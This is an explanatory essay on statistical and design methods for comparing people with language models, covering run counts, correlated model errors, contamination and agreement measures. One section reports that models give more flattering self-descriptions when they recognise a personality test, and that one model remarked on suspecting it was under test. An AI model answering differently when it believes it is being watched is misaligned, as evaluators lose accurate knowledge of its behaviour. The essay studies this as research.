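"Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike isn't much of a baker, and "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is better than everyone else. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had 108 people rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of the person in 60 such sentences. They also ran each sentence on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 20 times with each of four layouts of the rating scale, which produced 4,800 ratings.

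Both people and Llama rated ability lower after "even" than after "only", whichever direction the scale ran. People's ratings averaged 2.07 after "even" and 4.31 after "only", while Llama's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. Llama gave the top rating to every "only" sentence in every run, 2,400 times in all.

The temperature was 1.0, which lets ratings vary between runs, but they will rarely vary if the model gives one rating nearly all the probability. For example, if a model gives "5" a probability of 0.99999 and "4" the remaining 0.00001, raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of "4" to only 0.3%. Most sets of 20 runs would still contain only fives. Brousse and Radpour tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and Llama's answers hardly changed.

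The paper describes variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgement, and variation between people as real differences in interpretation. The second claim is a little too simple, because someone who rates Mike 4 today might rate him 5 tomorrow. Some human variation is therefore noise too, and researchers could measure how much by asking the same people twice. The claim about runs still holds, because running Llama again adds no new readers.

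This matters most when a researcher calculates a margin of error. Suppose the researcher runs each of four models 100 times, asking for a rating from 0 to 100. The models' averages are 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each model's runs have a standard deviation of 5. The overall average is 65. The researcher wants to know whether models in general differ from people, whose average is 60.

| | Treating each run as a participant | Treating each model as a participant |
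|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 400 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Standard error (standard deviation ÷ √sample size) | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 63.8 to 66.2 | 44.5 to 85.5 |

The first analysis shows a clear difference from people. The second is inconclusive, because four models that differ this much provide very little information about a fifth. Its interval is about 17 times as wide, partly because a sample of four requires a larger multiplier (3.18 instead of 1.96).

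Extra runs of the same model add little. By a standard formula, *n* runs in total, with *m* runs per model, are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between models. Here ρ is about 0.87, so the 400 runs are worth about 4.6 independent answers. With 1,000 runs per model, the figure would still be about 4.6.

Counting runs is sometimes valid. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that runs in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from one model's range of answers, so they can support a narrow margin of error for that model with that prompt. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts its runs as "LLM-participants", 60 per model in an early dataset, and calculates that using 30 would make its estimates less precise by a factor of about √2. This is sound for describing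 each model, but the label makes it easy to forget that a model's 60 "participants" are all the same system.

More runs can even make a conclusion worse if the aim is to predict people's answers. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement and a model agrees in 80% of its runs. With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the true figure. With 15 runs, the interval is just wide enough to include 60%, so the model is worth about 15 people on this question. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) turns this idea into a general method for choosing how many simulated answers to use.

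### Several models with the same habits

Adding models helps more than adding runs, but the calculation for four models assumed that they were independent. Models learn from overlapping text, developers train them further in similar ways, and some are direct descendants of others. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree of models from their behaviour alone, and largely recovers the real order of development, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

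*Expressing Social Emotions*, discussed earlier, shows how this can affect a comparison. It starts from a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would more strongly express emotions that bring people closer together, such as friendly feelings, while European Americans said this of emotions that set a person apart, such as pride. The researchers then told six models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B) to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile, and ran each prompt 190 times.

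All six models got the European Americans wrong in the same way, by making them express the friendly kind more strongly. If the models had been unrelated and each equally likely to err in either direction, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of this happening. But their ratings correlated 0.72 with one another on average, and only 0.47 with people's. The models also used less of the six-point scale. For the American persona, their ratings were as varied as if they had used 2.8 of the six points equally often, compared with 4.9 for people.

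Some of that agreement is inevitable, because all the models were answering the same questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about claims that models all write alike. It shows that much of the measured sameness comes from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, although some remains after a fairer comparison. The correlation between two separate groups of people would have been a useful baseline for the 0.72.

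Shared mistakes are better evidence of dependence between models than shared correct answers, since unrelated models can agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Meta models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Choosing models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are independent.

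*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. We can apply the formula for runs by treating the three models as one group and replacing ρ with 0.77. If their errors are about equally large, the three models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

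Newer models may be even less independent. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and the trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Choosing models with different internal designs may not be enough to avoid this similarity.

### Can personas supply the missing variety?

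Researchers sometimes try to turn one model into many participants by giving each run a different persona, with details such as age, occupation and political party. They call the result a silicon sample. Kamath and colleagues found that personas never produced as much variation as real people did. A more serious problem, seen in the social-emotion study, is that the differences between simulated groups can be wrong. Latin Americans in the survey expressed both kinds of emotion more strongly than European Americans, but five of the six models reversed this difference for the friendly kind.

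The researchers tried three changes. Raising the temperature made Qwen's answers much more varied, but its pattern of results then looked less like people's. Asking the models to choose between two personas or two emotions, instead of rating one at a time, led four of the six to say that Latin Americans are more expressive overall, but most still got the European Americans wrong. Switching the Mexican and Chilean personas from Spanish to English made all six models match the human pattern better, although Spanish had seemed fairer because the human participants had answered in it.

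Choices like these give researchers a lot of freedom. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how they affect silicon samples, testing whether each sample ranks individuals correctly, reproduces the distribution of answers, and recovers the correlation between two traits. A sample could easily pass one test and fail another. For example, if every simulated person scored ten points too high, the ranking and the correlation would be perfect but the distribution would be wrong.

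Personas also change what the experiment measures. A model told to answer as a 60-year-old Chilean predicts what such a person would say. Market researchers may need that prediction, but it doesn't show how the model would answer without the persona. A comparison of cognition should include runs without a persona and treat the persona runs as a test of what the model has learned about different groups.

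### From a few models to "AI"

Default settings are a reasonable choice when the claim is about the system that most users meet, but other settings are possible, and Lin recommends checking whether a result holds under them. Using temperature 0 does not remove the need for this check, because it may not represent how the model usually behaves, and small numerical differences between computers can still change the output.

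Updates can also change a model's performance substantially. Lin cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between March and June 2023. A researcher who compared people with "GPT-4" that spring and another who repeated the experiment that summer might have tested effectively different systems. Comparing dated versions would show whether a difference between people and a model persists after an update.

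A researcher who wants to generalize about AI systems must first decide which systems count. The human population changes slowly, and a statistician can at least describe what a random sample of it would be. AI models have no comparably well-defined population. If someone published enough slightly altered copies of Llama, a random sample of all models would consist mostly of those copies.

A more useful sample would include models from separate families, with different training data and methods as far as outsiders can tell, and would treat closely related models as one group. Lin suggests at least 20 models for the usual methods of estimating how much models vary, and with fewer than five he would describe only the models tested. Most of the studies above tested fewer than 20, and some tested fewer than five. The questions need sampling too, since a difference that appears on 60 sentences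 about "even" and "only" may not appear on others. A claim about the AI that people actually use needs a different sample, weighted heavily toward the default models of a few large companies.

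## What if the AI system has seen the experiment or recognises it as a test?

Even a well-chosen sample of models and questions gives misleading results if the questions were in the models' training data. Psychologists publish their materials, often with the answers people gave, and both can end up in that data, a problem called contamination. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell distinguishes contamination from "approximate retrieval", a term she credits to Subbarao Kambhampati. A model that wasn't trained on a question may still work out the answer from similar ones that it was trained on, without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. A model may also recognise from the prompt that it is being tested, and answer differently.

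### How each problem distorts a comparison

Suppose a model can solve half of all puzzles of a certain kind by reasoning, and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 puzzles in a test. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it scores 65%. If people also score 65%, the two look equally able, but the model would score only 50% on new puzzles.

Contamination can also make a model's mistakes look human. Articles about the bat-and-ball puzzle usually mention the popular wrong answer as well as the right one, so when GPT-3 got it wrong, it may have been repeating an answer from its training data. At least on well-known items, shared errors are therefore no better evidence than shared successes that models and people think alike.

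Similar items are harder to deal with because there is no exact copy to look for. Learning from them is also legitimate, just as a student who has practised a hundred equations is supposed to do better on the next one. Researchers want to know how far this learning transfers, and sometimes models apply it where it doesn't fit. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game, using AI tools to find the errors and a person to check them. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, with a paddle and a ball, when it was about key combinations.

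Recognising a test probably matters less for a logic puzzle, which has the same right answer whoever asks, than for questions about personality or morals, where a model can give the answer a tester is likely to approve of. If one version of a prompt looks more like an exam than the other, the difference in answers may come from that rather than from the feature the researcher meant to change.

Research on people has the same problems on a smaller scale. Someone who takes online studies every week may have met the bat-and-ball puzzle several times, and coaching can raise a person's IQ score without improving their reasoning elsewhere to the same degree. Participants also try to guess what a study is about, using cues that the psychologist Martin Orne called "demand characteristics". A guest who praises the expensive wine to please the host is responding to one. But a person remembers a few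 famous items, while a model may have been trained on most of the published literature. Researchers can ask people whether they have seen an item before and leave out those who have, but they can't rely on a model to know what was in its training data.

### Writing new variants

The main remedy is to change details of an item that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the ability being tested, such as the names in a story, the order of the answers or the symbols in a puzzle. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on something that the change removed.

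This reasoning works only if people answer the variants too, because a change that seems irrelevant may alter how the question is understood. Suppose a researcher adds to the ferry question that one of the boats carried only freight, meaning it as an irrelevant detail. Some readers will wonder whether the freight boat counts as a ferry. A model that answers "four" may have interpreted the question sensibly, and people's answers would show whether they read it the same way.

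### GPT-3 and the alphabet puzzles

The best-documented use of this remedy is in the dispute, discussed earlier, over whether models can reason by analogy. The dispute began when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one task, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the participant has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Some harder versions reverse the second string or put an x between its letters.

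GPT-3 did better than the 57 students who took this test. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would have got about 64%. It also tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle, and its accuracy across puzzle types had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs. In a second task, 40 students and GPT-3 completed three-by-three grids of digits. GPT-3 again did better overall, though the best student got everything right. People did better than GPT-3 at matching stories by their chains of cause and effect.

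Webb and colleagues invented the digit grids for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. But the grids follow the same kinds of rule as Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test, so the argument that followed was mostly about whether GPT-3 had seen similar items in training.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West rearranged the alphabet and used larger steps between letters in *Response* (2023). GPT-3 then failed most of the puzzles, while people continued to do well. Lewis and Mitchell tested such changes more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had moved, and others made of symbols. In one of the rearranged alphabets, b and u have swapped places, so "a u c d" becomes "a u c e". People and models both saw the alphabet printed out with each puzzle.

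On puzzles without complications, the 259 people who passed the attention checks did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the alphabet was unfamiliar, especially when it consisted of symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

The harder puzzles are less informative. People averaged only 36% with one complication, and they did much worse with symbols than with letters. Those variants were evidently harder for everyone, which the researchers would not have known without testing people.

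The participants Lewis and Mitchell recruited on Prolific also did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest original puzzles. The difference could come from the people or from the procedure. Either way, part of GPT-3's original lead depended on which human sample it was compared with.

### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit grids in two ways. In the original grids, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. One set of variants put it somewhere else, and another replaced the digits with symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

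| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

GPT-4 scored 9 points higher than people with the blank in its original position, but 29 points lower when the blank was moved. In a separate check on a simple grid, GPT-4 found the blank in all nine positions (GPT-3.5 found it in six), so trouble locating it is unlikely to explain the drop. The original layout may have been easier for the models because the missing entry came last, so they only had to continue the text.

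Replacing the digits with symbols, however, made almost no difference. The models' success on these grids can't have depended much on having seen the same digits together before. Because symbols have no natural order, Lewis and Mitchell left out the grids whose digits go up or down in steps, so this test can't show whether familiarity with number sequences helped the models.

Lewis and Mitchell's third test used 18 sets of stories. GPT-4 picked the right story every time when it was listed first and 13 times out of 18 when it was listed second. People scored 78% wherever the right story was listed. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right answers so that they no longer matched the original story sentence by sentence, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With so few stories, the difference between those two drops could be chance.

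### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the models had failed at counting along the rearranged alphabet, which the puzzles also require, rather than at analogy itself. They tested GPT-4 on alphabet puzzles with and without a tool for running code. GPT-4 got 21.7% right without the tool, but did about as well as the people they tested when it had the tool, which it used, without being told to, to convert letters into positions. When they told the version with the tool not to use it, accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped a little, but not enough to match people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the rearranged alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

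Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination, since the puzzles had been online before this version of GPT-4 finished training. Their 2024 preprint reports that GPT-4 with code did just as well on a test with a new alphabet. Without code, an older version trained before the puzzles appeared did just as badly as the newer one. Memorised answers would have produced a different pattern.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see which letter follows b in a rearranged alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. When they gave GPT-4 a rearranged alphabet, it always named the next letter correctly and almost always named the previous one correctly.

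These findings are compatible, because naming the letter after b is a different task from noticing that a replacement letter comes right after the one it replaced. GPT-4 could do the first and seems to have been poor at the second. But an analogy test is in large part a test of noticing how two things are related. The 10.8% therefore supports Webb and colleagues' account of where GPT-4 went wrong better than it supports their claim that the failure was incidental.

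The code also helped with some puzzles much more than others. The error counts in the preprint imply that GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 puzzles right. It solved 64 of the 80 that involved extending a sequence, moving a letter forwards or backwards, or removing a repeated letter, but only 6 of the 40 that involved sorting letters or replacing one that was out of place. Many of its wrong answers on those 40 followed a simpler rule that also fits the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them all. People make errors like this too, and Webb and colleagues thought the overall pattern was reasonably close to the human one.

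The reply shows that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating memorised solutions, since it could devise a workable method for an alphabet it had never seen. But GPT-4 may still solve the puzzles differently from people, who, as the researchers themselves say, don't need to write code to count a list. Counting also can't explain the results on the digit grids, because moving the blank adds nothing to count.

### Children and symbols

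Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, simplified the puzzles enough for children aged seven to nine. Each participant attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with a list of symbols. This table shows the average percentage of right answers.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
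| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

A researcher who used only the Latin puzzles would have ranked GPT-4o level with adults and well above children, but using only the symbols would have put it below the children.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested the counting explanation by asking the models which letters came one or two places before or after another. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which could account for their trouble with puzzles that skip a letter. But Claude 3.5 found the letters about equally well in all three alphabets and its analogies still got worse, so something besides finding letters in a list must have gone wrong.

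The study appeared in April 2026, but the researchers used models from 2024 and limited each answer to ten tokens. That left no room for reasoning in words, which had helped GPT-4 somewhat in Webb and colleagues' experiment. Live Science's *Scientists discover major differences in how humans and AI 'think'* reported Lewis and Mitchell's results as showing that AI "fundamentally lacks" a human capability, but results from a few models that had to answer immediately can't support such a broad claim.

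### Newer models

Reasoning models have done very well on another test of abstraction, ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a March survey, reports scores of more than 96% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models scored lower on the newer ARC-AGI-2, where about 75% of the people who try a typical task solve it.

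People also did better than AI systems on other new tests. In *A2RBench* (2026), people with no time limit outscored Gemini 3 Pro in every category of a set of 108 abstract puzzles. In *ARCANA* (2026), published in October, solvers had to apply an idea from the physical world to an abstract grid. People solved these tasks reliably, and a range of language models did clearly worse.

These results are more current than those from the alphabet puzzles, but they don't isolate the effect of familiarity. Lewis and Mitchell changed one feature of a puzzle and kept the rest, so they could tell what the models had depended on. A new test differs from the old ones in content and difficulty as well as familiarity, and a low score could be due to any of these. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, 2025) has the same limitation. It reports how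 reasoning models did on puzzles like Raven's matrices. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 86.6% to 17.0% on a version with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures contain. People might find that version harder too.

### The transparent bag

A similar argument took place over false beliefs. In a standard story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Someone who reads the label and can't see inside should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 handled such stories well. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, among other small changes, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

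Similarly, GPT-4 did well on Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test but failed the altered problem that Lin mentions. A high score on the familiar version therefore isn't enough to show that a model can reason about false beliefs. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may handle the altered stories without difficulty.

### Answering as if someone is watching

Aadesh Salecha and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can give more flattering answers when a prompt looks like a personality test. They gave several models questions from a standard personality questionnaire, varying how many they asked at once. When they asked more at once, the models' answers described someone more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Rewording the questions and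 shuffling their order didn't remove the effect.

The likely explanation is that a long list of such questions is easy to recognise as a personality test. But a model that answers many questions together may also keep its answers consistent, which could exaggerate any tendency it began with. To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that a single question comes from a personality test and compare its answer with the one it gives without that information.

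Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. That figure applies to one model and one set of scenarios. It also counts only written remarks, so it would miss any case where the model responded to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### What better designs can and can't fix

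If researchers write test items after a model's training has ended, the training data can't contain exact copies. Keeping the items private protects them for later studies. Mitchell describes how François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, published 800 of them and held back 200. But a commercial model runs on its owner's computers, so researchers have to give the owner the questions to test it.

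New items can still resemble old ones. Researchers can measure how much this matters by varying the resemblance in steps, as Lewis and Mitchell did by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate the further the alphabet departed from its usual order. A gradual decline like this suggests that the model depends on similarity to what it knows, if people given the same series don't decline too. Once a series is published, though, later models may train on it.

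Researchers can make a test harder to recognise by asking one question per conversation instead of presenting a whole questionnaire, or by putting the question inside an ordinary request. The model may still recognise the test without anyone noticing, and the disguise can also make the comparison less fair. Human participants have agreed to take part and know that someone will study their answers. If only the model believes the situation is real, a difference between its answers and theirs may reflect that belief. Researchers comparing people and models under test conditions should therefore tell both that they are in a study. To predict what either would do in everyday life, researchers need to observe both outside a study.

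## Which measures show likeness or difference?

The same answers can make a model look very much like people by one measure and quite unlike them by another, because each measure uses only part of the information in the answers. The coarsest measures reduce each group to a single average, while finer ones compare whole distributions or individual items.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

The accuracy gap is the share of items the model gets right minus the share people get right. If a model answers 74% correctly and people answer 70% correctly, the gap is 4 percentage points. The gap shows who did better on those items, but not which items either got wrong. For example, two participants could each get half the items right without getting any of the same items right.

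On yes-or-no questions, accuracy also depends on how readily someone says yes. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. Sensitivity is measured by d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where a hit is a correct "yes" and a false alarm is an incorrect one. The function z converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the grammar experiment by Dentella and colleagues, davinci2 accepted 69% of grammatical sentences and 51% of ungrammatical ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. davinci3 accepted about 95% and 83%, which gives about 0.7. So davinci3 was slightly better at telling the sentences apart, but its strong tendency to say "yes" made it slightly less accurate. The formula assumes that the evidence for both kinds of item follows bell curves of equal width. It also can't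 be used when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds half a response to the counts of hits and false alarms and one to the number of trials for each kind of item.

### Condition effects

To measure a condition effect, researchers subtract the average answer to the original prompt from the average answer to the changed one. They can then subtract the effect for people from the effect for the model. In the ferry example, accuracy rose by 35 percentage points both for people (from 60% to 95%) and for Model C (from 25% to 60%), so the difference between the effects is zero.

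But that result depends on the scale. People's odds of a right answer rose from 1.5 to 19, a factor of nearly 13, while Model C's rose from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of about 4.5. Both scales are valid, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the data can report either a match or a mismatch. This problem is worst when one group starts near 0% or 100%.

People and models can also show a similar effect while making different errors. In the 2-back task, a lure is a letter that appeared recently but not two places back. Both people and models wrongly call lures matches more often than other non-matching letters, but Hou and colleagues found that models also accept many of those other letters, which people reject. Researchers should therefore report the results for each condition as well as the difference between conditions.

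### Fit across items

An experiment with many items can show whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's. The usual measure is R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. If *h* is people's average for an item, *m* is the model's, and H and M are the averages of those across all items, then:

- r = Σ(*h* − H)(*m* − M) / √[Σ(*h* − H)² × Σ(*m* − M)²]
- R² = r²

Suppose people rate the likelihood of three events as 10, 50 and 90, and a model rates them 45, 65 and 85. R² is 1, the highest possible value, because the model's ratings plotted against people's form a straight line. Yet the model rates the first event 35 points more likely than people do. A model that answered 90, 50 and 10 would also have an R² of 1, because squaring its correlation of -1 removes the minus sign. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the correlation and the average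 distance between the ratings, which is about 18 points for the first model and 53 for the second.

R² also depends on which items the researcher chose. Models usually agree with people about near-certain and near-impossible events, so adding more of these can raise R² even if agreement about uncertain events doesn't improve.

For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues plot a point for every answer option, comparing the share of people who chose it with the share of model runs that did. This can overstate the similarity. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of two options on one question and 95% do on another, while the model chooses it in 60% of runs on both. R² is about 0.71 because the model prefers the same option as people on each question, even though its answers don't reflect the difference between the questions at all.

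### How much fit to expect

Whether an R² of 0.5 is good depends on how reliable the human averages are. If only a few people rated each item, the averages will be partly noise, which no model can predict.

Split-half reliability measures how consistent the participants' average answers are. The researcher randomly divides the participants into two halves, averages each half's answers to every item, and correlates the two sets of averages. Chance may make the correlation from a single split unusually high or low, so Wu and colleagues average the results of 100 splits. The calculation requires individual answers, and they wanted at least ten for every judgement, so they could do this for 179 of their 258 experiments.

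Each half has only half the participants, so its averages are noisier than those of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full sample from the correlation between halves, r:

- full-sample reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.6, the corrected figure is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in each half's averages comes from real differences between items and 40% from noise. Doubling the number of people halves the noise variance, which leaves 60 parts real difference to 20 parts noise, and 60 / 80 is 0.75.

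This gives two reference levels for a model's fit. A second group of people, as large as the first, should correlate with the first at about 0.75, which is an R² of 0.56. A model that gave the true population average for each item would have an R² of about 0.75, because its answers would contain no sampling noise. So a model could match the first group more closely than the second group does and still differ from the population averages.

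With these data, a model with an R² of 0.5 predicts nearly as well as another group of people. If the reliability were 0.95, a second group would reach an R² of 0.90, and the same model would fall far short. Without a reliability figure, readers can't tell which of these cases a reported fit represents. High reliability also doesn't guarantee that the averages hold for other populations, since both halves of the data come from the same sample.

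### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can match when the answers behind them don't. Suppose four people rate an item 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 50 in all four runs. Both average 50. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how far the answers would have to move for one distribution to become the other. With equal numbers of answers, the researcher sorts both sets, pairs them in order and averages the differences:

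- W = (|20 − 50| + |40 − 50| + |60 − 50| + |80 − 50|) / 4 = (30 + 10 + 10 + 30) / 4 = 20

When the two sets contain different numbers of answers, the distance is the area between their cumulative curves, which plot the share of answers at or below each point on the scale. Dividing the distance by the length of the scale makes experiments with different scales comparable, so a distance of 20 points on a 100-point scale becomes 0.2.

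Different errors can produce the same distance of 20. A model that answered 40, 60, 80 and 100 would also be 20 points away from these people, but it would have the right spread and an average that was 20 points too high. Reporting the average and the spread alongside the distance distinguishes the two cases.

The Wasserstein distance needs a scale on which some answers are closer together than others. For unordered categories, such as which of three suspects is to blame, researchers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They average the two distributions, P and Q, to get a midpoint, M, and measure how far each is from it:

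- JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *p*, *q* and *m* are the shares of one category in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over all the categories. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If people split evenly between two options and a model always picks the first, the midpoint is 75% and 25%, and the divergence is about 0.31.

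This measure can mislead on a rating scale because it ignores the order of the ratings. If every person answers 50, the divergence is 1 whether the model always answers 51 or always answers 100. The Wasserstein distance is 1 point in the first case and 50 points in the second.

Both measures also need a baseline from a second group of people. Small groups will usually be further apart than large ones, so the baseline groups should be about the same size as those in the main comparison. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to correlations and cannot correct a distance for sample size.

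### Entropy as a measure of spread

Sometimes researchers want to know only whether a model's answers are as varied as people's. The standard deviation, a familiar measure of this, mostly reflects how far answers lie from the average. If half the people answer 5 and half answer 95, the standard deviation is 45, although only two different answers occur. If the answers were spread evenly over the ten values 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, it would fall to about 29.

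Entropy measures how evenly people use the available answers. For separate categories it is:

- H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The two-answer group has an entropy of 1 bit and the ten-answer group has 3.3 bits. Kamath and colleagues preferred entropy for this reason. Their ratings came from a continuous slider, so they used differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a smooth curve:

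- h = −∫ *f*(x) log *f*(x) dx

Unlike entropy for categories, differential entropy can be negative when answers are tightly bunched. If every run gives exactly the same number, differential entropy has no finite value unless the researcher smooths the data first, and the amount of smoothing then affects the result.

Entropy doesn't depend on where on the scale the answers fall. A group that uses the numbers from 0 to 20 evenly has the same entropy as one that uses 80 to 100 evenly. Two groups with equal entropy are therefore equally varied, but they may still disagree completely.

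### Missing the same items

Two participants can get the same score but fail on different items, and the measures so far can all miss this difference. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure of it called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors already used to check whether two raters agree.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right, and 70 of those are the same. Each gets 10 right that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 10. They therefore agree on 80 items, counting both shared successes and shared failures. But two participants who are usually right will often agree by chance. If *p* and *q* are their accuracies, the calculation is:

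- chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68
- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means two respondents agree as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image-recognition networks, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. A standard network, ResNet-50, had a kappa of 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so the brain-inspired design made little difference to which pictures were hard for the network.

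They regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy, since two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps. The claim of necessity also needs qualifying, because two people who use the same strategy will have a kappa of about 0 if their only mistakes are random slips. A low kappa between a person and a model is therefore informative only when the kappa between people is clearly higher.

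In a real case much like the worked example, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with Gemini 3 Pro on 500 questions about a large collection of documents, and gave both the same search engine. Each got about 82% right, but kappa was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed. After one search, people could already answer about half the questions, compared with about 12% for the model, which caught up by searching repeatedly.

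### Limits and refinements of kappa

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two participants are equally accurate, kappa is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure to produce the observed agreement, if their results on the remaining items were independent. In the worked example, the model would copy the person's result on 37.5% of items and agree by chance on 68% of the rest, for a total agreement of 80%.

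This simple reading fails when accuracies differ. If the person gets 80% right and the model gets 95% right, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person also missed every item that the model missed. If the model gets everything right, kappa is 0 however the person answers. A model can therefore seem less human by this measure only because it has become more accurate.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of these, including Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Athreya and Malladi argue that this shortfall isn't an artefact of higher accuracy, because kappa depends on how the two sets of errors vary together, which accuracy doesn't determine. But Klein and colleagues' bounds show that accuracy does limit the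 values kappa can take, so some of the shortfall could still come from higher accuracy. High accuracy didn't make a human level of consistency impossible, though, since four models achieved both.

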